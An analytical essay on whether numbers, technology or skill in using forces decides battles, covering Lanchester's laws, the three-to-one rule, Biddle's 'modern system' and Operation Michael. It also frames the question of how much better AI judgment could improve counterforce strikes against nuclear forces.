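# Skill in using forces versus numbers and technology in deciding military outcomes, and what it implies for AI and nuclear forces

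## Three explanations of victory and the question they raise about AI

Historians, political scientists and soldiers disagree about what decides battles and wars. Most of them emphasize how many troops and weapons each side has, how advanced the weapons are, or how well each side uses its forces. Governments use these explanations when they set the size of an army, divide a budget between new equipment and training, or estimate how many of their own soldiers a war will kill. The disagreement now also matters for artificial intelligence, because an AI might improve a military's decisions without adding any weapons.

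Numbers clearly matter. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft compared 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying armed forces by population, then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of these wars. Numbers don't explain the other 28.5 percent, and the weaker side's share of wins rose from 11.8 percent in 1800–49 to 51.2 percent in 1950–99. These figures are thin evidence about fighting itself, though, because a great power can give up on a colonial or guerrilla war without losing its battles.

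In 1982 about 6,400 British troops landed in the Falkland Islands against slightly more than 13,000 Argentines, who surrendered 27 days later. *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (Dupuy, 1997) sees no British technological advantage and attributes the one-sided ground battles to training, doctrine and determination, though Dupuy admits that reliable data on this war were hard to get. Dupuy also recounts a conversation between a visiting American general and the Israeli chief of staff Rafael Eytan, whose army had just beaten Syrian forces in Lebanon. The American asked whether the victory showed that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. Eytan answered that the result would have been the same if the two armies had swapped weapons. His answer implies that skill decided the outcome regardless of weapons, but it is a winning general's untested opinion.

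The Gulf War of 1991 was a surprise of another kind. The favourite won, at a fraction of the expected price. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, counts 240 dead among the 795,000 troops of the US-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. That is fewer than one in 3,000, and less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its famous victory of 1967. Forecasters had expected far worse. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects the main predictions. (The institute is a research group that carries on Dupuy's work of studying combat through historical data.)

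| Forecast | Expected losses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US military estimate, as the press reported it in September 1990 | 20,000–30,000 dead and wounded | Reportedly computer war games |
| Barry Posen, November 1990 | 4,000–10,000 dead and wounded | Loss rates in Normandy in 1944 and in Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 |
| Joshua Epstein, December 1990 | 3,000–16,000 dead and wounded | A mathematical combat model |
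| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Fewer than 1,000 killed | A qualitative comparison of the two armies |
| Official US count afterwards | 148 killed in action, 467 wounded | |

Mearsheimer's forecast came closest, although he ran no model, and the Dupuy Institute credits him with a fair estimate of the gap in quality between the two armies. Taking skill seriously did not guarantee an accurate forecast, however. Dupuy took it more seriously than almost anyone, yet the institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) concedes that actual losses fell below even the bottom of his range. Epstein defended his own forecast in the Los Angeles Times article *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991), saying that the Iraqis had not resisted and that a model of war does not apply when there is no war. Biddle disputes that the Iraqis did not resist. He says the conscripts at the border gave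 up, but units of the elite Republican Guard fought back and even counterattacked.

### The three explanations

Biddle later sorted the whole literature into three groups, which the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes.

Material preponderance (the institute calls it "numerical preponderance") means having more troops and weapons, or more of the population, industry and money behind them. Theorists of international relations mostly explain victory this way, because they need a measure of power they can compare across countries. So do planners who rely on the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength.

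The technological explanation of victory has two versions. In the first, a new weapon shifts the advantage between attack and defence for everybody, as the machine gun favoured defenders and the tank later favoured attackers. The second compares the two sides' equipment, tank against tank and missile against missile, and predicts that the better-equipped side will win. Operations researchers, who model combat mathematically, tend to use the second version. It has also had political backing: the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* describes technology as the central driver of the Pentagon's programme for remaking the US military, and contrasts Biddle's work with it.

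Force employment is the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons. Military staffs and historians have always written about it, but modellers often treat it as a constant or leave it out because they believe they cannot measure it. Biddle's *Military Power* made it the centre of a theory about how troops survive modern firepower. In that theory force employment interacts with materiel, and Kugler, in a 2005 review of the book, reads Biddle as giving it a role as large as those of numbers and technology. That claim is more moderate than the theory's reputation, since it does not say that skill beats everything.

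According to Biddle, all three families of explanation were plausible, but there was little reason to be confident in any of them. Nobody had found good empirical support for the three-to-one rule, and forecasts based on force employment also had a poor record. *Conventional and Interstate Warfare* (Chenoweth, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a Harvard course session, still presents the same three as the competing explanations.

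Are there only three? The institute raises the doubt in its title without naming a fourth. A better argument for the doubt comes from Dupuy's own formula for combat power, which the Dupuy Institute reprints:

P = S × V × CEV

Here S is the strength of the force, with its weapons scored for lethality. V stands for the circumstances of the battle, such as terrain, surprise and the advantage of defending. CEV, the combat effectiveness value, is the fighting quality of the troops and their leaders. V does not fit the three-way scheme, because terrain can decide a battle but is not a matter of numbers, technology or doctrine. Surprise is harder to place, since it is usually planned and to that extent belongs to force employment. Morale is also hard to place, because the institute counts it as force employment, while Biddle's definition covers only doctrine and tactics. The three families are useful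 for sorting arguments, but an analyst who attributes everything left over after counting weapons to "skill" will include some effects of terrain and luck.

### What counts as an outcome

Analysts of land war measure success by ground taken or held, losses, time taken, or victory in the war as a whole. A side can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another.

In the southern half of the battle of Kursk in July 1943, a German offensive ran into deep Soviet defences and failed to take the ground it sought. Yet Dupuy calculates that every 100 Germans inflicted 5.8 casualties a day and every 100 Soviets 1.2, a German advantage of nearly five to one per soldier. Dupuy attributes the offensive's failure to Soviet numbers, but German skill explains the uneven casualties, so the explanation depends on which outcome is being explained. Dupuy's figure counts casualties inflicted per soldier,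 unlike the more common loss-exchange ratio, which is one side's losses divided by the other's. A large army can do badly on either measure and still win.

Millett, Murray and Watman (1987), in *The Effectiveness of Military Organizations*, define effectiveness as the process by which armed forces turn resources into fighting power. They do not infer it from victory, because that would make the Soviet army more effective than the Finnish one in the winter of 1939–40, when the Finns lost but got much more fighting power out of far fewer resources. They also separate the political, strategic, operational and tactical levels, and argue that doing well at one can hurt another. For example, American troops in Vietnam might have fought better tactically by closing with the enemy instead of relying on artillery and air strikes, but more of them would probably have died, and support at home would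 have suffered.

Which explanation is right can depend on which outcome is being explained. The political scientist Daryl Press argued that coalition technology and coalition skill were each enough to produce the one-sided result of 1991. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replies that explaining a one-sided victory is easier than explaining losses as low as the coalition's. Israel's victory in 1967 was also one-sided, and skill without any new technology might well explain it. But the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's, and Biddle holds that something new must account for that difference. He proposes the combination of new weapons and a badly trained opponent, which could be correct even if Press is right about why the victory was one-sided.

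### Whose skill?

"Skill" can mean at least a commander's cleverness, a staff's planning, or the trained ability of thousands of crews and squads. Dupuy tried to isolate the commander's contribution at the battle of Antietam in the American Civil War, where the Union general McClellan had 89,000 men and the Confederate general Lee had 39,000. After allowing for Lee's advantage as the defender, Dupuy put the expected ratio of combat power at 1.4 to 1 for the Union, or 0.71 to 1 from Lee's side. He scored the actual result, based on ground held, mission accomplished and casualties, at 1.16 to 1 for Lee. Lee's side therefore did 1.63 times as well as expected (1.16 divided by 0.71). Dupuy assumed that Northern and Southern soldiers were equally good, attributed the difference to the generals, and rated Lee 10 and McClellan 6.

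The 1.63 is what remains after the other factors are estimated, so it includes any errors in those estimates as well as Lee's generalship. It measures generalship only if the troops really were equal. Dupuy's rule that superior combat power always wins has a similar problem, because it is nearly true by construction when the analyst infers quality from the result. The way to test a quality score is to derive it from past battles and use it to forecast the next one.

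The effect of planning is also hard to isolate. Early American plans for the Gulf War probably involved a frontal attack with one Army corps. The plan that President Bush approved sent two corps around the Iraqi flank. Because the plan became cleverer as the force grew, the result doesn't show how much the planning contributed.

The skill of crews is the most concrete of the three. In the Gulf War battle at Wadi al Batin, Biddle estimates that at least 76 Iraqi T-72 tanks fired from stationary positions at point-blank range and scored between four and eleven hits in total. Even a brilliant general in Baghdad could not have fixed that on the day, because it would have taken years of gunnery practice.

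An AI system that gives better advice to commanders and staffs improves the first two kinds of skill. It does not directly improve gunners' accuracy unless it also runs the gun or trains the crew. So evidence that "skill" wins battles is not by itself evidence that better decisions at headquarters would win them.

### Nuclear forces and the question about judgment

Applying these explanations to nuclear weapons extends them beyond the cases they were based on. *Military Power* excludes nuclear conflict and guerrilla war. Dupuy thought that new weapons had changed warfare only after armies built tactics around them. He allowed one exception, strategic nuclear weapons, and called their full significance unclear because no war had tested it.

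Nuclear powers keep their long-range weapons in silos, on mobile launchers, in submarines and on bombers, though not every nuclear power has all four. A silo is a hardened underground tube at a fixed location, which an opponent usually knows. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a missile and survives by moving and hiding. Submarines hide in the sea. Bombers sit on known airfields and survive by dispersing or taking off in time. These arrangements protect a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. An attack on the weapons themselves, rather than on cities, is called counterforce.

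To destroy a hidden launcher, an attacker has to find it, track it until a weapon arrives, and hit it. The attacker then has to check whether the strike worked to know where to send a second missile. The chances of success at each step multiply. If finding, tracking and striking each succeed nine times in ten, independently, the attacker destroys about 73 out of 100 launchers and has to worry about the 27 that survive.

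Judgment here means choosing what to do with given information and forces, rather than inventing or building better ones. It includes deciding which valley a drone should search next or whether to fire another missile at a launcher that may already be destroyed, but not building a second drone. Software that extracts more from an existing image is a borderline case, because it improves the information without changing the sensor.

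Suppose an attacker keeps the same sensors and strike assets (the weapons that destroy a target and the aircraft, ships or launchers that deliver them) but replaces a competent human staff with the best decision-maker imaginable, working from the same information. How many more of the opponent's nuclear weapons would the attacker destroy, and how many would be left to fire back?

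## How numbers and quality trade against each other

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wrote about air warfare in 1914, devised the usual way to calculate how much better a small force must be to match a large one. M. Osipov published much the same equations in Russia in 1915. Lanchester reasoned from how shooting works, without offering battle data, and got two answers depending on whether the shooters can see their targets.

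### Lanchester's two laws

Take two forces, A and B, made up of units that could be soldiers, tanks or aircraft. Every unit can see the enemy, aims at one target, and switches to another after a kill. A's losses per minute then depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how fast each of them kills. If a is the number of B's units that one of A's units destroys per minute, and b is the reverse, then

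dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves dA/dB = bB/aA, or aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives

aA² − bB² = constant

The constant keeps its starting value throughout the battle. If it is positive, B runs out of units first; if it is negative, A does; and if it is zero, the two sides destroy each other. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units, which is Lanchester's square law. Numbers count twice because an extra unit adds fire and also gives the enemy one more target.

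Suppose 100 units face 200, and each of the 200 has an effectiveness of 1. The larger force has a strength of 200², or 40,000. The smaller force needs four times the effectiveness per unit to draw, since 4 × 100² is also 40,000. With five times the effectiveness, its strength is 50,000 and it wins with about 45 units left, because the surplus of 10,000 equals five times the square of the number of survivors.

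The second law covers unaimed fire, where each side knows roughly where the enemy is but can't see individual targets. A shell fired into a wood is more likely to hit somebody if the wood is full of soldiers, so losses now depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters:

dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing the loss rates as before gives dA/dB = b/a, so aA − bB stays constant and a side's strength is its effectiveness times its number of units. Under this linear law, the 100 units need only twice the effectiveness to draw with 200, and with five times the effectiveness they win with 60 left.

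How far better decisions can replace missing hardware depends heavily on which law applies. To match its enemy, a force outnumbered ten to one needs units that are each ten times as effective under the linear law and a hundred times as effective under the square law.

### What the laws leave out

In the equations, every unit fights from the first minute, on featureless ground, until one side has no units left. Commanders can change all of these conditions, and much of tactical skill consists of doing so.

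Concentration is the clearest case. Take 100 units against 120 of equal quality. In a single battle under the square law the 120 win with about 66 left. But if the 100 catch the enemy in two separate groups of 60, they beat the first group with 80 left and the second with about 53 left. The outnumbered side wins without a better weapon or a better shot, because its commander chose where and when to fight. (The manoeuvre fails under the linear law. The 100 would have 40 left after the first group and would lose to the second.)

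Cover lowers the rate at which attackers kill defenders. If the attackers can aim at them only a quarter of the time, 100 defenders can match 200 attackers, provided they keep up their own fire. Terrain and preparation have a similar effect. Dupuy estimated from past battles that defending multiplies a force's combat power by about 1.3 to more than 3. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Tag 3-1 Rule*, he estimated that even a hasty defence in gentle, rolling country with some vegetation adds more than 50 percent.

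Withdrawal also changes how many units each side loses. If the 200 units in the first example break off after losing 40, the better force loses only about 16 of its 100, compared with 55 in a fight to the finish. Real units nearly always stop before annihilation, but nobody has a reliable figure for when. Dorothy Kneeland Clark looked for such a "breakpoint" in infantry battalions in 1954, and the Dupuy Institute's *Tag Trevor N. Dupuy* notes that she found it less clear-cut than it seemed. She had to settle for the working definition that a unit has lost its effectiveness when it can no longer carry out its mission.

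The equations can still hold, since a modeller can always include the effects of cover or terrain in a and b. But these coefficients depend partly on what commanders and troops do, not just on the weapons, so a calculation that uses values from a firing range leaves out most of the effect of skill.

### How well the laws fit recorded battles

Lanchester's laws fit poorly on the whole. Janice Fain tested them in 1977 on 60 short engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, in an article now in the Dupuy Institute's *Category Lanchester Equations*. She used a method that an earlier analyst, Willard, had applied to battles from 1618 to 1905, comparing the ratio of the two sides' casualties with the ratio of their starting strengths. Under the linear law the casualty ratio should not depend on numbers, and under the square law the larger side should lose fewer men than its opponent, other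 things equal. In both data sets, however, the larger side tended to lose relatively more. Taken literally, Willard's result would mean that troops become deadlier as their own numbers shrink, and he concluded that the equations should not be used for large battles. Fain's data were also so scattered that no straight line fitted them well.

More likely, the battles weren't comparable. A small force tends to accept battle when it has good ground, good troops or no choice, and a large one often attacks prepared positions, so the historical record doesn't separate the effect of numbers from the effect of circumstances. Fain got a more sensible result when she replaced raw numbers with Dupuy's combat-power scores, but those scores count skill and terrain as part of strength, so her result supports the law only under that broader definition.

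Attrition equations have matched casualties in some battles. Engel found a reasonable fit to American casualties on Iwo Jima, and a study of Korean War battles predicted casualties to within 1 to 13 percent. But the modellers in the Korean study made the simulated units follow the tactics that the real units had used, so it is decent evidence only that the equations work when the tactics are supplied. Later tests on two large databases, for the Ardennes and Kursk, failed. When the Dupuy Institute plotted force ratios against casualty ratios for 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991, it found mostly noise in both periods. The plots give little support to Lanchester's argument that concentrating forces gives a greater advantage in modern warfare than it did in ancient warfare.

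### The three-to-one rule

The three-to-one rule for attackers is the best-known attempt to forecast outcomes from force ratios, but its versions contradict each other. In the one that the Dupuy Institute attributes to the US Army, a defender facing three-to-one odds has an even chance of holding. In a version from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the US military, both sides lose the same fraction of their forces at three to one if the defender has prepared positions in mixed terrain. In a 1958 Army manual, casualties are inversely proportional to combat power, so an attacker with a three-to-one advantage would lose a third as many men as the defender, whereas in RAND's version the same attacker would lose three times as many.

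The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus the 752 Case...* (2019) tests the first version. It lists how often the attacker won in division-sized engagements between 1904 and 1991:

| Attackers per defender | Attacker won | Engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% | 77 |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% | 150 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% | 123 |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% | 56 |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% | 53 |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% | 48 |
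| 3.50–3.98 | 77% | 30 |
| 4.06–5.87 | 65% | 66 |
| 6.06–7.90 | 88% | 17 |
| 8.20–17.87 | 100% | 22 |

Attackers had about an even chance of winning when the two sides were roughly equal in number. Removing 102 engagements in which the attacker made only a limited effort raised most of the percentages further. So the Army's version of the rule is wrong as a description of past battles. Numbers still help, but the attacker's success rate did not rise steadily between ratios of about 2.5 to 1 and 6 to 1. Christopher Lawrence, who runs the Dupuy Institute, attributes the unevenness to terrain, surprise, air support and human factors. Some of it may be chance, because each range of ratios has only about 50 cases. Earlier battles fit the rule even less well. The institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) counts 13 battles in which the attacker had less than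 half the defender's numbers, and the attacker won 54 percent of them.

Generals mostly attack at one to one when something else favours them, so these win rates don't show how often such attacks would succeed if generals were told where to make them. A planner who has to attack a particular fortified place on a particular day can't assume a 55 percent chance of winning.

RAND's version is about losses, and Paul Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, worked out what it implies. If F is the ratio of attackers to defenders and the square law holds, then

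attacker's fractional loss rate ÷ defender's fractional loss rate = 9/F²

For the two rates to be equal at F = 3, each defender must kill nine times as fast as each attacker. Davis stresses that this very large advantage doesn't apply to mobile warfare.

Davis also shows that needing three to one in one sector does not mean needing three to one for the whole war. If a front has ten sectors with 10 defending units in each, an attacker with 150 units can put 30 into each of three sectors, which is three to one, and still have 60 for feints along the rest of the line. In Davis's calculations, the break-even ratio for a theatre with several corps is typically about 1.5 to 1. It falls to 0.8 or 0.9 in mobile combat where the defender has no special advantage, so an attacker could break even while slightly outnumbered. The defender can respond by moving reserves to the threatened sectors, or by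 breaking off, regrouping and fighting again elsewhere. How fast each side can do this determines the ratio as much as the weapons do. Davis assumed the square law for convenience and does not claim it is generally true, so his exact ratios deserve less trust than his point about concentration.

The level of analysis mattered politically in the 1980s, when analysts argued over whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Mearsheimer relied on the three-to-one rule. Epstein used Dupuy's data to argue against it, Mearsheimer questioned the data, and Dupuy defended the data in the last article of the exchange in 1989. Much of the dispute was about whether a static ratio can measure military power at all, and no later test has settled that question for a war that large.

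### RAND's case for quantity

Burdette et al. (2026) use the square law in RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* to argue that AI favours quantity over quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their main example, in which 300 autonomous jets fight 950 cheaper drones and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left.

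RAND credits the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, with roughly a ninefold advantage in quality over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. It treats this as about the most that quality can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. By the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have offset it.

The other assumption is about price. American fighters have been getting more expensive for a century. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* recalls a Pentagon official's finding in 1979 that their unit cost had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. To win by numbers, a side used to have to spend more in total than its opponent. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. The robotic fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and it can be stored for years like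 a missile. At that price, 950 drones cost as much as about 202 J-20s. If the 300 superior jets cost about the same as J-20s, the winning side has spent only about two-thirds as much as the losing side. AI helps here by making extra aircraft affordable, not by making a fixed number of aircraft more effective.

The argument depends heavily on the square law. ScienceBlog describes the jets as able to kill nine aircraft for every one they lose, but in the model that is true only when the numbers are equal. Against 950 drones, they start by killing fewer than three for each jet lost, and they average about 2.2 over the whole battle. Under the linear law, the jets would kill nine drones for each loss whatever the numbers, so the 950 drones would shoot down only about 106 jets before all being destroyed. A draw would then take 2,700 drones, which would cost nearly twice as much as the jets. With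 drones 4.7 times cheaper, buying more aircraft is better than buying better ones until the quality advantage exceeds about 22 to 1 under the square law, but only 4.7 to 1 under the linear law.

Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's journal *Air Power Review*, found that data from several air campaigns do not follow a tactical square law and instead show an asymmetry between attacking and defending. This is a problem for RAND's argument, which models air combat. Swarms of autonomous drones might fit Lanchester's model better than crewed fighters did, since software could coordinate their fire, but there are no records of such battles to test this. The direction of RAND's argument looks sound, because aircraft without pilots could be much cheaper. Its claim that nine-to-one quality loses to slightly more than three-to-one numbers is much weaker.

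Another difficulty with Lanchester's equations is that they describe a steady stream of fire, while drones and missiles arrive in salvos, as Erik Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, worked out separate equations for salvos, in which a weaker but dispersed fleet can destroy a stronger one if it fires effectively first. Davis accepts the economic case for quantity. He calculates that the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile would buy more than 130 small attack drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the drones destroy 13 times as much for the money. But he thinks that the old advice to mass forces now gets troops killed at long range, because cheap sensors find a large formation and cheap drones hit it. He argues that an attacker has to stay dispersed until it has suppressed the enemy's drones, concentrate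 briefly to take the objective, and then disperse again.

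## How the modern system protects forces from firepower

The advice to disperse, concentrate briefly and disperse again is older than drones. European armies had adopted a version of it by 1918, after three years of failed attacks on the Western Front. Biddle based *Military Power* (2004) on what they learned, and he calls the whole set of methods the modern system. It aims to reduce exposure, the share of a force that an enemy can see and hit at a given moment. Troops whom the enemy can't see or hit are safe even from very good weapons, and an army can reduce its exposure without buying anything.

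### Why movement became fatal

Dupuy devised an index for comparing weapons across centuries. It multiplies a weapon's rate of fire by the number of targets per strike, its accuracy, its reliability and a factor for range. According to the Dupuy Institute, an early twentieth-century semi-automatic rifle scores nearly five times as high as a mid-nineteenth-century muzzle-loader, and a Second World War machine gun scores ten times as high as that rifle. The index assumes unlimited ammunition and ideal conditions, which infantry came close to providing when they walked upright across open ground in close formation, as many did in 1914.

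Machine guns were only part of the problem. The history blog ACOUP's *Collections* (2021) points out that attackers could often take the enemy's forward trenches after a heavy enough bombardment, sometimes losing no more men than the defenders did. But the shells also tore up the ground and roads that the attackers needed to bring up reinforcements, so they could not break through the rest of the enemy's position.

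*Military Developments of World War I*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes how armies worked on this problem through slow trial and error that killed hundreds of thousands of people. By 1918 the main armies had converged on similar methods. Stevenson, in *Joint or All-Arms Warfare on the Western Front, 1918*, adopts the historian Jonathan Bailey's description of the result as the birth of the modern style of warfare. Stevenson also notes that the Allies gained superiority over Germany in the same year that movement returned to the battlefield. Because numbers and methods improved together, the Allied victories of late 1918 are a poor test of what tactics contributed.

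### How attackers reduce their exposure

Cover protects soldiers from fire, and concealment keeps the enemy from seeing them. A stone wall does both, while a hedge or a smokescreen only hides them. Using cover and concealment slows troops down and limits them to ground that protects them. Following a ditch around a field, for example, takes longer than running across it. Hidden troops also see less, and they give away their position when they shoot.

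Eight soldiers can hide in many places where a battalion can't. Dispersion (spreading troops out) lets them use small folds in the ground and leaves fewer of them within reach of any one shell. The Dupuy Institute observes that even as weapons became deadlier, there were fewer targets for them on the battlefield. But dispersion also causes officers to lose control, because a captain can't see or shout to soldiers scattered over half a mile. A scattered unit also has trouble concentrating its fire on one point.

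Attackers still have to cross open ground at some point, and suppression protects them while they do. Suppression means firing to keep the enemy from shooting or moving, whether or not the fire kills anyone. A machine-gunner is harmless while he is lying at the bottom of a trench. A short bombardment can keep him there without wrecking the ground, but the protection ends moments after the firing stops. The attackers therefore have to follow close behind their own shells, and a mistake in timing leaves them exposed to unharmed defenders.

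Scattered troops who depend on cover can't advance in a line on one officer's order, so they use small-unit manoeuvre. Each group finds its own way forward, and one group usually fires while another moves. The leader on the spot chooses the route because nobody further back can see it. This requires long training and junior leaders whom their superiors trust. Biddle thinks many states can't or won't meet these requirements. Authoritarian rulers fear officers who act on their own initiative, class and ethnic divisions undermine trust, and conscripts who serve briefly don't have time to learn. *Breakthroughs* (Posen, Heginbotham and colleagues, 2009), a comparison of five tank offensives of 1944, gives examples. Officers in many Arab armies would not make tactical decisions themselves, partly because political leaders afraid of coups had discouraged it, and by 1941 Stalin's purges had probably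 had the same effect on Soviet officers.

Combined arms means using infantry, tanks, artillery, engineers and aircraft together so that each makes up for what the others lack. Tanks can destroy machine guns that would stop infantry, and infantry can clear out the hidden anti-tank guns that would stop tanks. A defender who crouches in a trench to escape shells is badly placed when soldiers with grenades arrive. The different arms have to train together and co-ordinate their movements, and none can advance much faster than the slowest.

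These methods are for companies and battalions. For a whole campaign, Biddle adds differential concentration, which means holding most of the front thinly and massing troops at the point of attack. The attacker can then try to break through into the enemy's rear, which can capture a great deal of ground quickly and with few losses but rarely succeeds. A more cautious attacker can seize a limited piece of ground, consolidate, and start again, which carries less risk of overextension but gains less ground.

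### How defenders reduce theirs

Defence in depth spreads a defender's positions over several miles. Few soldiers are within range of the first shells, and attackers who overrun the forward positions arrive at the next ones tired, disorganised and further from their own guns. A defender who packs all his troops into the front trench exposes them to the opening bombardment and has none left to stop attackers who get through. The history site Roads to the Great War (2023) describes the British scheme of 1918, which put a third of each division's troops in a front zone. The British planned to fight mainly in a battle zone about two miles behind it, with a rear zone further back in case the battle zone fell. Defence in depth can mean giving up ground, and a government with a large city ten miles from the border may refuse to plan on losing the first five miles.

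Depth also gives reserves time to arrive. A defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he keeps some units well behind the front and sends them to the threatened sector. They are mostly safe while they wait. But a division held in reserve isn't at the front on the first day, and it is a good target for aircraft while it moves up.

A prompt counterattack catches troops who have just captured a position while they are still exposed. They don't know the ground, have no prepared defences facing the right way, and may have lost touch with their artillery. The counterattackers, however, have to leave their own cover. Biddle also mentions that forces able to counterattack strongly look suitable for invading a neighbour, so some governments avoid building them.

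### The formal model

An appendix to *Military Power* turns these ideas into equations. The inputs include each side's troop strength, the technology of its weapons and the geometry of the theatre. They also include choices about how to fight, such as how wide a front the attacker advances on, how fast he tries to go, and how much of the force is exposed. The outputs are casualties, ground gained and time taken, which Biddle keeps separate instead of combining into a single score for military power.

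Much of the model comes down to a race between the attacker's advance and the defender's reserves. In a much simplified form, the attacker breaks through if

depth of the defence ÷ speed of the assault < distance of the reserves ÷ speed of the reserves

Attackers who advance half a mile an hour get through a defence three miles deep in six hours. Reserves that start 60 miles away and travel at five miles an hour take 12 hours to arrive, which is six hours too late. If the defence is nine miles deep, the attackers need 18 hours, and the reserves arrive with six hours to spare.

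The attackers could respond by doubling their speed and crossing the nine miles in nine hours. But troops in a hurry skip reconnaissance, leave cover and outrun the artillery that suppresses the enemy, so fewer survive to reach the far side. In Biddle's account, an army that uses the modern system moves at a moderate pace. The attacker's best speed and the defender's best depth depend on each other, so Biddle also treats the choices as a game and looks for a saddle point, a pair of choices at which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

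What happens when weapons improve? A second simplified calculation, also with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. Let e be the exposed share of a force and k the share of exposed troops that the enemy kills in an hour. The share of the force still alive after t hours is

(1 − e × k)ᵗ

Suppose an old weapon kills 10 percent of exposed troops an hour and a new one kills 50 percent. After three hours the losses are:

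| | Old weapon | New weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone exposed | 27% | 88% |
| 5% exposed at any moment | 1.5% | 7% |

The new weapon adds about 60 percentage points to the losses of the exposed force and less than six to those of the well-handled force. The theory's central prediction is that better weapons devastate armies that fight in the open and do much less harm to armies that fight well, so the gap between the two grows as technology advances. The well-handled force's losses still rise nearly fivefold, and it would have to cut its exposure from 5 percent to 1 percent to bring them back to the old level. Biddle accepts that, although the principles of 1918 still hold, armies have to carry them out to a higher standard with each generation of weapons.

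Biddle also expects the gap to grow for a reason that the simple formula leaves out. Much of the improvement in weapons since 1914 has been in the range at which they can kill exposed troops, as Mackubin Owens explains in his review for the Ashbrook Center. A gun that can hit a tank at two miles is a great advance in a desert, but it is worth little more than its predecessor in a forest where the crew first sees the enemy at 200 yards.

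Several other predictions follow. If both sides use the modern system, a century of new weapons should change the results of battles only moderately. Extra troops should help most when their army can keep them alive long enough to concentrate them. Adopting only half of the system may not be enough against advanced weapons, which can destroy whatever remains exposed. A skilled army should be able to beat an unskilled one with considerably more equipment, though not always. According to the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Biddle* (2006), Biddle allows that numbers and technology sometimes overwhelm a more skillful use of forces, and he thinks coalition technology would probably have won the Gulf War whatever the tactics.

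Better judgment at headquarters could quickly improve some of the model's inputs, such as the width of the front, the speed of the attack and the number of divisions in reserve. But exposure depends mostly on how well soldiers and junior leaders are trained. Better orders can't fix poor training in time for the next battle, just as they couldn't have fixed the Iraqi gunnery at Wadi al Batin.

### Why Biddle chose hard cases

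When a large, modern army beats a small, badly equipped and badly led one, every theory of victory explains the result, so the case doesn't help in choosing between them. Biddle therefore looked for battles in which numbers and technology favored one side and force employment favored the other.

The Germans broke through in Operation Michael in March 1918 with few tanks and, by Biddle's reckoning, only a modest advantage in numbers. The British failed to break through in Operation Goodwood in July 1944, despite having masses of tanks, command of the air and far superior numbers. Theories that explain results by the weapons of the age predict the opposite outcomes. According to these theories, machine guns and artillery favoured the defence in 1918, so an attack like Michael should have failed like the offensives before it, while the British advantages in 1944 should have made Goodwood succeed.

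Hard cases like these can show that numbers and technology don't fully explain results. They are weaker evidence that force employment was the missing factor, because other things also varied from battle to battle. Testing that claim requires the details of each battle.

### Operation Michael, March 1918

The German army attacked on 21 March 1918 near Saint-Quentin in northern France. It planned to break through, head north-west to the Channel ports and drive the British into the sea. Military Wiki counts 72 German divisions against 26 British infantry divisions and three of cavalry, with 23 French divisions arriving later. The military history site Weapons and Warfare gives somewhat lower German numbers but divides them between the two British armies that faced the attack:

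| | British divisions | Miles of front | German divisions opposite | German advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Army (Gough) | 12 | 42 | 43 | 3.6 to 1 |
| Third Army (Byng) | 14 | 28 | 19 | 1.4 to 1 |

The Germans also had 2,508 heavy guns to 976. They broke Gough's Fifth Army but not Byng's Third Army, and advanced up to about 40 miles, an enormous distance by the standards of the previous three years.

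Biddle attributes the breakthrough to German assault tactics and a shallow British defence. The Germans had learned to advance in small groups under a carefully planned bombardment. The British had the three-zone scheme, but Fifth Army had too few men to carry it out properly. The scheme worked where the British had enough troops. Roads to the Great War judges that it served Third Army fairly well at the start of the battle and was excellent against a secondary German attack at Arras. Weapons and Warfare supports Biddle's point about German tactics, finding that the two sides had been roughly equal in morale, tactics and weapons for most of the war but were no longer equal in tactics by March 1918.

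The table is still awkward for Biddle, because the Germans succeeded where they had 3.6 divisions for every British one and failed where they had 1.4. You would predict the same result from numbers alone. Each of Gough's divisions held three and a half miles of front, against two miles for each of Byng's, so the weak defence and the bad odds occurred in the same place and we can't separate their effects. *The German Offensives, 1918* likewise calls Fifth Army the weaker army and notes that the British had lost five divisions from their order of battle since October 1917.

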